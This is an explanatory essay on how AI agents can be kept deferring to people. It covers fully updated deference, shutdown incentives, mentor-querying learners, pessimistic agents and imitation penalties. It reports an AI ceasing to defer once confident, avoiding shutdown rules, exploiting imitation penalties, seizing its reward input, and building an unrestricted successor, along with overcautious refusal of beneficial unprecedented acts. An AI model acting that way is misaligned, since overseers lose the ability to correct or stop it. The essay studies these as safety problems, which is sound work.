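If an AI defers because it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised this objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's research group. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to listen when people talk about colours, but not when they say they don't want paperclips.

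The AI may stop deferring even before it has finished learning. Suppose the AI in the bliss example could work out the right answer by studying people for a while, with no loss from the delay. Studying them and then deciding for itself would be worth 95, compared with 66 for deferring now to someone who is 80% accurate, so it would prefer to keep the decision while still uncertain. In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's choice is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that other sources could give the AI an incentive to learn from those first and then decide for itself.

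If only results matter, an AI that has learned people's values correctly does little harm when it stops deferring. The objection is therefore most serious when the AI has become confident and is wrong, as in Carey's example. That makes it largely a consequence of the earlier problem of a model that leaves out the truth. It matters because people want an off switch mainly for when the AI's learning has gone wrong, which is when its uncertainty is least dependable.

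Some defenders of the approach reply that an AI will never be fully updated, because people's values change and new options keep appearing. The reply is convincing for everyday choices. Alice knows before her assistant does that she has stopped liking curry, so it always has something to learn from her about dinner.

The argument for deferring is less convincing for permanent bliss. Lasting uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer only if the person can resolve some of it, and people may know no more than the AI about a state that nobody has experienced. If neither can learn anything further, the AI is back to comparing averages, and +45 is better than 0. If the person's choices do carry information, the AI can often learn from them and then decide for itself. The argument therefore applies only when she knows something relevant that the AI can't find out except by letting her choose.

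### Deferral as a rule

The alternative is to require deferral whether or not the AI sees a reason for it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a "feature" or a "bug" that a value learner stops obeying when it thinks it knows better. Milli and colleagues treat it as a feature, since people give bad orders, while Carey treats it as a bug, since the AI can be wrong about which orders are bad. The disagreement is about whether the person or the AI's model is more likely to be mistaken. It may well be the person when the task is ordinary and the model is well tested, but nobody has been able to test the model on a novel and irreversible action.

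Binding the AI to a person's decision can lose value if the AI is right. If she judges correctly 60% of the time, binding the AI to her decision about permanent bliss loses 8 compared with acting at once. This figure assumes that every refusal is final, because the off-switch game ends after one move. In practice, a person who refuses permanent bliss can usually change her mind later, but one who accepts it cannot. At the same accuracy, there is a 38% chance that the offer is good and she refuses it. If she accepts a year later, she still gets 90. The rule makes up the lost 8 if about 23% of these mistaken refusals are reversed within the year, as long as people who were right to refuse don't change their minds. An AI that repeated the offer every year until each person gave in would not meet that condition.

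A harder problem is that a rule does not change the AI's goal. If the AI expects a better result from acting alone, it has an incentive to avoid situations in which the rule applies. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive through the AI's rewards. A large reward for shutting down leads even a working AI to shut down when nobody needs it to. Under the other approach, called utility indifference, the AI receives a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have received by continuing, so small differences can decide what it does. In Carey's example, the AI accepts shutdown if avoiding it would leave it slightly worse off, but not if avoiding it would leave it slightly better off.

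Carey therefore asks that, in addition to a rule, the rest of the system have no incentive to remove or ignore the shutdown code and a slight incentive to keep it, even when the system's beliefs about human values are wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

The rule also needs a limit, because an AI that deferred on every decision could do no better than its supervisor, who would have to approve even routine choices such as flights and dinners. If the AI must defer only on actions that are both novel and irreversible, it can handle the rest itself, but it must recognise when a situation is unlike anything it has seen.

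## Asking a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar

An AI that defers only on novel and irreversible actions has to learn to handle everything else, and machines usually learn by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show where trial and error fails. An agent can take either of two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing it can observe beforehand shows which is which. It can't run a small test because its first choice is permanent. It can only guess, and if each action is equally likely to be the bad one, it ends up in Hell half the time.

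*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states the problem in terms of regret, here meaning how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. Suppose that in one environment action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions swap roles. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that starts with A has no regret in the first environment and a regret of about 1,000 in the second. An agent that picks its first action at random has an average regret of about 500 in both. Whatever the agent does, its regret in at least one of the environments grows in proportion to the number of steps. Learning theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

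Most of learning theory assumes away the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs require that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others that someone resets it at regular intervals. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only on how well it acts from the situation it has reached. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) uses such a standard and acknowledges the awkward consequence that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, because it could do nothing better there.

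Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that to be sure of becoming optimal in every computable environment, an agent has to keep trying everything, including things that look dangerous. Unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed by its own actions or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

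### What a mentor adds

A mentor can tell the agent about an action that neither of them has tried. A surgeon, for example, knows which arteries not to cut without having cut them. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge an agent needs to avoid traps in any task a person can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. People can pass on this knowledge one case at a time by answering the agent's questions.

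In the designs below, the agent defers to the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar and remembers what she did. (*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a different arrangement, in which a learner pays for an expert's answer and learns to correct it.)

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer to her when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero, but the proof gives no limit on how long that takes.

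The aim is for the agent's performance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

### When asking rarely is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in general no agent can both ask its mentor only rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the overall chance of avoiding one is the product of all the payoffs. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove that if the agent's questions become a vanishing share of its steps, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor would never cause one.

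The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps and that there are 10,000 equally common sections. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of them, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 1 in 77,000. The worst case requires far more sections than questions, so that most sections get none, and far fewer sections than steps, so that the small risks add up.

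Two conditions together rule this out. The first is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that an agent could learn it from examples if its mistakes did no lasting harm. A doctor who orders a biopsy for every X-ray spot above a certain size has a learnable policy, because the agent only has to find one cut-off. A mentor who gives unrelated answers to 10,000 questions does not, because knowing 9,999 of the answers wouldn't help the agent predict the last one.

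A common measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the policies in a family can give every combination of yes and no. For cut-off rules it is 1, because no such rule calls for a biopsy of the smaller of two spots but not the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for the theorem if situations arise with some randomness. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. It is infinite even for cut-off rules.

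The other condition is that advice carries over to similar situations, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. If the mentor advises an action in one situation, taking that action in a second situation can be worse than what she would choose there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot, for example, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate the condition, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent only has to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant old one, and doesn't need to know L or the full description.

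Neither condition is enough on its own. In the example with 10,000 sections, advice carries over to close neighbours, but the mentor's policy isn't learnable. If the policy is learnable but advice doesn't carry over, any mistake might be fatal, and an agent that is still learning will make some.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this work to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Their algorithm starts with an empty memory and a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight. At each step it does the following:

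1. It observes the situation and proposes an action. The probability of proposing each action is the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It searches its memory for the nearest past situation in which the mentor advised that same action.
3. If that situation is within a fixed distance, called the familiarity threshold here, the agent carries out its proposal.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what she advises, and stores the situation with her advice.
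5. It also asks at random with a fixed probability, whether or not the situation is familiar. It then cuts the weight of every policy that disagrees with her answer to about 37% of its previous value and rescales the weights.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 mm and the memory holds one case, a 3.0 mm spot for which the mentor advised against a biopsy. If the agent proposes no biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot, it acts without asking. If it proposes no biopsy for a 5.0 mm spot, it asks, because the nearest case supporting that choice is 2.0 mm away. The mentor orders a biopsy, and the agent stores the case. The next spot measures 4.9 mm. If the agent proposes a biopsy, it acts without asking. If it proposes no biopsy, it asks, because the similar 5.0 mm case supports only a biopsy. The agent also has to ask the first time it proposes any action, since no earlier case supports it.

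The weighted vote limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how bad each one can be. In a familiar situation, a mistake adds at most L times the threshold to the risk.

When a random question comes up in a familiar situation, the agent carries out its own proposal even if the mentor disagrees, and uses her answer only to improve later proposals.

An agent trying to earn rewards can do worse than its mentor by choosing a worse action than she would in the same situation, or by ending up in worse situations than she would have reached. Plaut and colleagues limit both kinds of loss. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, their measure of regret counts the loss at every later step, whereas a measure that compares the agent with a mentor who also starts from Hell would not.

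The agent never observes its rewards, so the guarantee holds whatever the rewards are. This is attractive for an AI that is unsure what people value, because it can do nearly as well as the mentor without working out her values. But the AI also has no way to find out if she is wrong.

### The number of questions

In plain words, the bounds promise that over a long enough run, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor becomes as small as anyone likes, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. How long this takes depends on n, the number of dimensions, or roughly how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions over T steps both scale as

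T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the familiarity threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)). For a million steps, the exponent is 3/4 in one dimension, which gives about 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions it is 21/22, which gives about 534,000.

| Dimensions | Familiarity threshold | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
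| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent needs stored cases close to any situation it might meet, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of cases it needs. At intervals of a tenth of the side length, a line takes about ten cases, a square about a hundred, and a ten-dimensional cube about ten billion. The algorithm partly compensates by loosening the threshold so that less similar situations count as familiar, but it still asks more questions in ten dimensions than in fewer.

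Most of these questions would remain even with a better detector of unfamiliar situations. The algorithm sets the probability of a random question to the share in the table, so in ten dimensions the agent asks at random on 53% of steps, however familiar the situation is. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar, and the bound on the number of those questions, ignoring constant factors, is about 1,000 in one dimension and 285,000 in ten.

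The figures also leave out how widely the situations are spread. The bound includes this spread as a factor raised to the power n, the number of dimensions, so doubling the spread doubles that factor in one dimension but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. The bound is then far above a million questions in a million steps, so it gives no information about the mentor's workload.

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Producing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The agent must also observe everything relevant and measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem. Their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking, so one improvement they suggest is to give it a set of examples at the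 start. This seems the most promising route, because an AI that offers people anything like permanent bliss would already have a great deal of data about them.

### Learning from a safe but imperfect mentor

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, uses a finite list of hypotheses instead of measuring distances. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The numbers of situations and actions are also finite. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every situation she must have at least a small probability of taking a best action. Within those limits, her choices can be as bad as she likes.

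At regular intervals, the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis it still finds credible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps. If she would never take it under at least one of those hypotheses, the agent lets her act instead. The agent learns from everything it observes and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

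This agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor drives safely but picks among the safe routes at random. Once the agent is confident that she sometimes takes a particular route, it can infer that the route is safe. It can then take the fastest of these routes every time. Kosoy therefore measures regret against the best possible policy, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only performance close to the mentor's.

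The bounds look much better as well. If the agent cares about roughly the next million steps, its regret scales as about 32,000, and the number of times it hands over scales as only 32. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by 1,000. The regret bound is then 32 million, more than the million at stake, and it remains uninformative until the agent's horizon exceeds about a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues also object to the finite list of situations. An agent could eventually ask about every situation on such a list, but a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice.

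*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts the approach to an agent that doesn't know the rewards either and has to learn them from the mentor. It also shows that no agent can guarantee a good result in two worlds if the same action is a trap in one and necessary for the best result in the other, and nobody can observe a difference beforehand. A mentor helps only if she knows which world she is in. If she only has beliefs about it, the agent can at most achieve the best result as judged by those beliefs.

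### A mentor for permanent bliss

The offer of permanent bliss is a Heaven or Hell problem with odds of 95 to 5. An agent that used the 2025 algorithm and measured similarity well would handle the first moment correctly. It would have no similar case in memory, so it would ask the mentor whether it leaned towards accepting or refusing. Even to refuse without asking, it would need a similar case in which she had advised refusing.

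The guarantee adds little to this, because it covers a million steps and the offer is only one of them. An agent could be quite careless about permanent bliss and still satisfy the theorem. Suppose the mentor would earn the full reward of 1 at every step, and the agent could lose nearly all of it by making one wrong choice at the start. A bound of 32,000 on expected regret still allows that to happen about 3.2% of the time, and the bound in ten dimensions allows it 53% of the time. These figures again ignore constants, but even the lower one is not far below the 5% chance that made the offer worrying.

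People would therefore rely mainly on the mentor's judgment. An agent that copies her has no regret even when she is wrong, since regret measures only how far the agent falls short of her. If she is 60% accurate, as people may be about options they have never experienced, there is a 2% chance that the offer is bad and she accepts it anyway. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their guarantee means little unless the mentor is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

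Kosoy's conditions may be impossible to meet here. The mentor must never accept a bad offer but must sometimes accept a good one, and she can't do both if she can't tell them apart. Refusing every offer would be safe, but then the agent would never learn that accepting can be right.

A mentor who realises she doesn't know whether permanent bliss is good can sensibly leave the offer open while people look for an answer. She only needs to know that she has no basis yet for saying yes.

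Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so she always gives the same advice in the same situation. The agent would store her "not yet" and might apply it to a similar offer years later, even if someone had found the answer in the meantime. It could avoid this only if its description of the situation included what people had learned since.

An agent with no mentor can still refuse to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing and receive a reward of 0. Its gains are capped but its losses are not, and when it does nothing, it doesn't learn what acting would have brought. Their algorithm explores only in situations that are not too far from familiar ones, so that no single mistake is catastrophic. But they also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones,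 there is no safe way to explore and the agent should always do nothing. An agent in that position would refuse permanent bliss forever, even though the offer is probably good.

### Similar in what respect?

The agent asks about permanent bliss only if it can tell that the offer is unlike anything in its memory. Suppose, as before, that its description of a life omits the freedom to leave, and that it scores ten other features from 0 to 1. The mentor once approved a long holiday that had the same scores as permanent bliss, except that it scored 0.9 for contentment instead of 1. The two are 0.1 apart, well within the ten-dimensional threshold of 0.28. If the agent proposes accepting the offer, it will treat the situation as familiar and go ahead. It may ask the mentor a random question at that moment, but it will accept the offer whatever she replies.

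This is worse than overriding a refusal, because the mentor may never get the chance to refuse. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because the mentor's approval of the holiday doesn't carry over to a state that nobody can leave, no matter how close the agent's measure puts the two. The agent also can't detect the problem from its results, since it never observes its rewards.

If the freedom to leave is added as an eleventh feature, scored 1 for the holiday and 0 for permanent bliss, the distance increases to about 1 and the agent asks. But if that feature counted for only a tenth as much as the others, the distance would be 0.14 and the agent would again go ahead without asking.

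A separate check for irreversibility would catch this case, because an agent can recognise that an action removes all other options without knowing whether anyone would mind. According to the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn to recognise irreversible changes from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, there is probably no way back from the second to the first. The agent would have no such record for permanent bliss, because nobody has entered it, but it could tell from the terms of the offer that nobody can leave. The check would not help with a reversible option that differed from familiar ones in some other way that the agent had not accounted for.

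Including every feature that might matter would make the mentor's work much harder. Going from five features to ten raises the bound on questions in a million steps from about 316,000 to 534,000, and irrelevant features make ordinary situations look new. To keep the list short without omitting something like the freedom to leave, designers would need to know in advance what people care about, which is what the AI was supposed to learn.

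## Agents that assume the worst and respect precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent whose designers do not need such a list. The agent considers a very large number of possible explanations of how the world works, including some in which a new kind of action ends in disaster for a reason nobody has thought of. It picks the plan with the best result in the worst credible case, which is why Cohen and Hutter call it pessimistic.

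Worst-case agents date back to the 1990s, but Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that takes every conceivable disaster seriously can find something wrong with any plan, so Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least likely explanations.

### How the agent chooses

An explanation here is a complete rule for predicting what the agent will observe, and what reward between 0 and 1 it will receive, after any series of actions. The agent starts with a probability for each explanation and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

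1. It ranks the explanations from most to least probable.
2. It keeps them, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to more than a fixed share β.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any explanation it has kept. It picks the plan for which this figure, the pessimistic value, is highest.
4. It draws one explanation of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do.
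5. It hands the choice to the mentor if her estimated result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose the agent has three explanations and can either try something novel or keep to the status quo.

| Explanation | Probability | Worth of the novel act | Worth of the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
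| Second | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

An expected-value agent would act, because the novel act is worth 0.859 on average. At a β of 0.95, the pessimistic agent acts too. The first two explanations add up to 0.97, so the agent drops the third, and the worst remaining result is 0.7. At a β of 0.98, the agent keeps all three, so the worst result of the novel act is 0 and the agent stays with the status quo.

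The agent may still call the mentor. Suppose the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that she would take the novel act. At a β of 0.98, it draws the first explanation 90% of the time and estimates her result at 0.9, which is 0.4 above the pessimistic value. It calls her if the margin is smaller than that gap, which happens a fifth of the time. It draws the second explanation 7% of the time, and then calls her a tenth of the time. The total chance of a call is therefore 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.1, or about 19%.

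The permanent-bliss example has only two explanations, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The agent accepts the offer if β is below 0.95 and otherwise refuses it, regardless of the size of the payoffs. At a β of 0.94, it would accept even if a bad offer lost a million, and at 0.96 it would refuse even if a bad offer lost only 1.

An agent with the familiarity threshold of Plaut and colleagues would ask about permanent bliss immediately, but a pessimistic agent might not. Refusing is worth about 0.91 on a scale where −1000 becomes roughly 0 and +100 becomes 1, so the mentor could improve on it only slightly. With the same margin as before, the pessimistic agent would call her about once every 23 steps if it was sure she would accept, and never if it was sure she would refuse.

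### What Cohen and Hutter prove

In the long run, the agent's plans do at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it calls on her falls to zero. The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it doesn't count any earlier losses.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, even though heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent eventually picks heads more than half the time, no matter how close β is to 1.

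Their main safety result is that, for any given kind of event, the agent will with high probability never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1. With the same high probability, either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens. The result covers any kind of event that a program could recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the record of what the agent has seen and done.

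The proof pairs the true explanation of the world with a pessimistic one that makes identical predictions until the event first occurs, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps considering the pessimistic explanation, and any plan that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then prefers another plan, or calls the mentor if every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.

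Let w be the starting probability of the true explanation, and let c be the twin's probability divided by w. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w).

If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be within 0.00000000001 of 1 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. A β of 0.98, which was cautious enough in the small example, gives no guarantee here. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true explanation gains probability. If that probability reached one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

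This approach could help with the feature missing in the previous section, the freedom to leave. Designers would not have to think of it and add it to a description of a good life. The agent would only need observations, such as the terms of the offer, from which some program could determine that the state was permanent.

Pessimism may also help when the agent is unsure what its rewards measure. They might track how content people are or what people value, which could include being free to leave. If the evidence so far fits both explanations equally well, a pessimistic agent that keeps both will avoid putting people in permanent bliss. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument, which they call informal, about an agent that could seize the keyboard people use to enter its rewards.

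The guarantee applies to one kind of event at a time. No β could prevent every unprecedented event, because every moment is unprecedented in some way. If the agent gives simpler explanations more weight, as is common in this kind of theory, it guards most strongly against unprecedented events that are easy to describe. Preventing the first case of a person entering a state nobody can leave would require a much lower β than preventing the first surgery on a patient called Maria on a wet Tuesday.

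### Why nobody can run the general agent

These results assume that the true explanation is in the agent's collection and that the mentor's policy is among its models of her. They also assume that the agent never receives a reward of 0, though it can imagine one. The first assumption is safe only if the collection is enormous, for example if it contains every explanation a computer program could express.

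The agent then has to assign probabilities to infinitely many explanations and compare plans that extend indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm, but it is practical only for very simple collections of explanations. If each reward counts for 1% less than one a step earlier, and the agent needs to estimate values to within 0.01, it must look 459 steps ahead. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations, which gives more than 10⁴¹⁴ possible futures. The performance results are also limits, with no indication of how long the agent takes to approach them.

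### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to an agent that receives no rewards and tries to act as a particular person would. The agent keeps the models of her that it finds credible and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks her with the remaining probability.

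Suppose there are three credible models of how a mentor would respond to the offer of permanent bliss.

| | Refuse | Accept | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Third model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If all the models assigned the same probabilities, the imitator would never ask. If one credible model assigned zero probability to accepting, the imitator would accept only when the mentor herself accepted.

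Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agency. The imitator had 531,441 models of how an employee chose restaurants for three demanding clients. A client quit once there was clear statistical evidence that the recommendations did not follow the pattern she wanted. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit.

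This is encouraging, but the true pattern was always among the models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Their theory also explains little of the result. They prove an upper limit on the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking. If all the models start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far above 32,768, the largest sum possible in a run of that length. Another theorem shows that events that are extremely unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, but this bound tightens very slowly as the events become rarer.

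The imitator matters for language models because developers often train them to earn rewards while penalising them for straying too far from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail after something unprecedented happens. An ordinary imitator is then unsure what a person would do, so it gives some probability even to actions that no person would take. If it gives such an action a 1% chance, an agent that is certain to take it incurs a penalty of only about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, and can go ahead if its total penalty allowance is larger than that. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

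If the asking imitator replaced the ordinary one, the penalty would be infinite whenever a credible model ruled the action out. The paper calls this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In an experiment with the language model Mixtral 8x7B, the reward-seeking agent exploited the ordinary imitator's uncertainty as predicted, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. The researchers could not test the asking imitator because it also requires too much computation.

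### A simpler pessimist

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The agent maximises ordinary expected value, and its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its starting beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it regularly receives rewards near 1, it believes that a new scheme could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

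In the three-explanation example, suppose the novel act earns −L under the third explanation instead of 0. Its expected value is then 0.859 − 0.03L, which falls below the status quo's 0.5 once L exceeds about 12. The agent hands control to a mentor when even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. If L is 999, this happens when every plan has at least a 0.2% chance of earning −L forever.

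The resulting safety guarantee is stronger than the earlier one. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own plans never cause that event before a mentor does. The guarantee has no failure probability and does not depend on how complicated the world is.

But every extra bit in a program doubles the L it requires. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed letters, requires an L above 10³⁰. The upper limit on the number of safety calls grows in proportion to L, so it would also exceed 10³⁰. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that it would be.

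Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent comes to match or beat the best of several mentors at almost every step, and they show how quickly this happens, which the 2020 paper does not. The agent learns from its mentors by handing them control at random for long stretches. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the schedule for these handovers would leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

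This agent is not computable either. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) presents a related but practical method. It shifts an agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions towards the less favourable possibilities, but does not guarantee anything about unprecedented events. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their design and say that only experiments can show whether it can be both safe and useful.

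They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Building a successor would be unprecedented, but the guarantee covers it only if L is large enough for a program that recognises such an event.

### The price of respecting precedent

The rule also blocks beneficial actions that have no precedent. Suppose a pessimistic agent designs a completely new kind of vaccine. However carefully it studies the vaccine, it cannot rule out the hypothesis that all goes well until the first injection and everything goes wrong afterwards. Only an injection could provide evidence against that hypothesis, so a mentor has to give the first one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to achieve things that none of its mentors can.

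Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to be useful anyway. They suspect that people very often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and an agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit many of these. Their argument is plausible for booking flights or scheduling operations, where a better plan can combine familiar steps, but it is less reassuring for medical research, where the aim is often to do something for the first time.

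A mentor can also set a bad precedent, for example by wrongly accepting permanent bliss for someone. That person will report being content. If the agent's rewards depend on such reports, they will stay high, and the agent will stop considering the explanation in which putting the first person into this state ruins everything. It might then do the same to other people without consulting the mentor.

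A stricter setting would require more precedents. In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, if L is a thousand times the required minimum, the agent's own plans cannot cause an event until it has happened at least 36 times. But more precedents help only if they can reveal the mistake, and reports of contentment from people in permanent bliss can't reveal it.

The mentor has an easier task than a supervisor who must spot every dangerous proposal, because the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. However, she may take over in a situation she would never have created. For example, a surgeon who takes over halfway through an operation may have no safe option, even if she would not have made the first cut.

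Precedent also favours the status quo. In the three-explanation example, the status quo is worth 0.5 whatever happens. If it too were worth 0 under the third explanation, the agent would call the mentor. But a bad status quo is not enough to make the agent call her. For a person in severe pain, refusing permanent bliss is worth −200 under both explanations, and the worst result of accepting is −1000. The agent's own plan is to refuse, although accepting is better by 245 on average under the example's probabilities. The costs of delay affect its choice only if they make waiting worse than the worst result of acting.

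Existing arrangements may also be unjust. In a country where women had never voted, a pessimistic agent running the elections would not give them ballots until someone else had. People could still change the law and hand out the ballots themselves, since the rule limits only what the agent does on its own. This is a good defence of the rule where people can act without the AI, but a weaker one for discoveries that only the AI could make, because a mentor cannot set a precedent for something she is unable to do.

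## What questions cost the people who answer them

The mentors in the last two sections never get tired, even if an agent asks them hundreds of thousands of questions. Real people have other work to do, and their answers may get worse as they answer more questions.

A question takes a person's time and interrupts whatever she was doing. It delays the task if the agent waits for her reply, and it can make her answers to later questions less accurate.

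An agent can account for time and delay with the simple rule that it should ask when the answer is worth more than the question costs. Suppose Alice's answer about a flight is worth $5, interrupting her takes $2 worth of her time, and the fare will probably rise by $1 while the assistant waits. The assistant should ask, and it can work this out without knowing what else it will ask her that day.

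The harm from lost accuracy, by contrast, varies with what comes next. Tiring Alice does no harm if this is the last question of the day, but it may do a lot if the assistant will need her judgment on something important in an hour.

### Fifty small questions before a grave one

Suppose an AI has fifty small questions for someone, about things like dinner and errands. Each answer is worth 0.3 after subtracting the value of her time. The question about permanent bliss comes last. Her answer to it is worth 21 if she is 80% accurate, and nothing if she is less than 65.5% accurate.

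An AI that considers one question at a time would ask all fifty small questions, because each answer is worth more than the burden of giving it. But if they tire her so much that her accuracy falls below 65.5%, her answer about permanent bliss is worth nothing, and the AI gains only 50 × 0.3 = 15. It would have gained 21 if it had skipped the small questions and asked about permanent bliss while she was fresh.

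| What the AI does | Gain from small questions | Gain from the bliss question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everything, with bliss last | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Asks only about bliss | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Asks about bliss first, then everything else | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Asks everything, with bliss last, and doesn't notice that she is tired | 15 | −8 | 7 |

In the last row, her accuracy has fallen to 60%, but the AI still treats her as 80% accurate. This mistake loses 8, as before. The third row is based on the assumption that her answers about dinner are just as useful when she is tired.

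The simple rule goes wrong because it ignores how each question lowers the accuracy of her later answers. If her accuracy falls evenly from 80% to 65.5% over the fifty questions, each one lowers it by 0.29 percentage points. That reduces the value of her answer about permanent bliss by 145 × 0.0029, or about 0.42. Each small question gains only 0.3, so asking it is a net loss.

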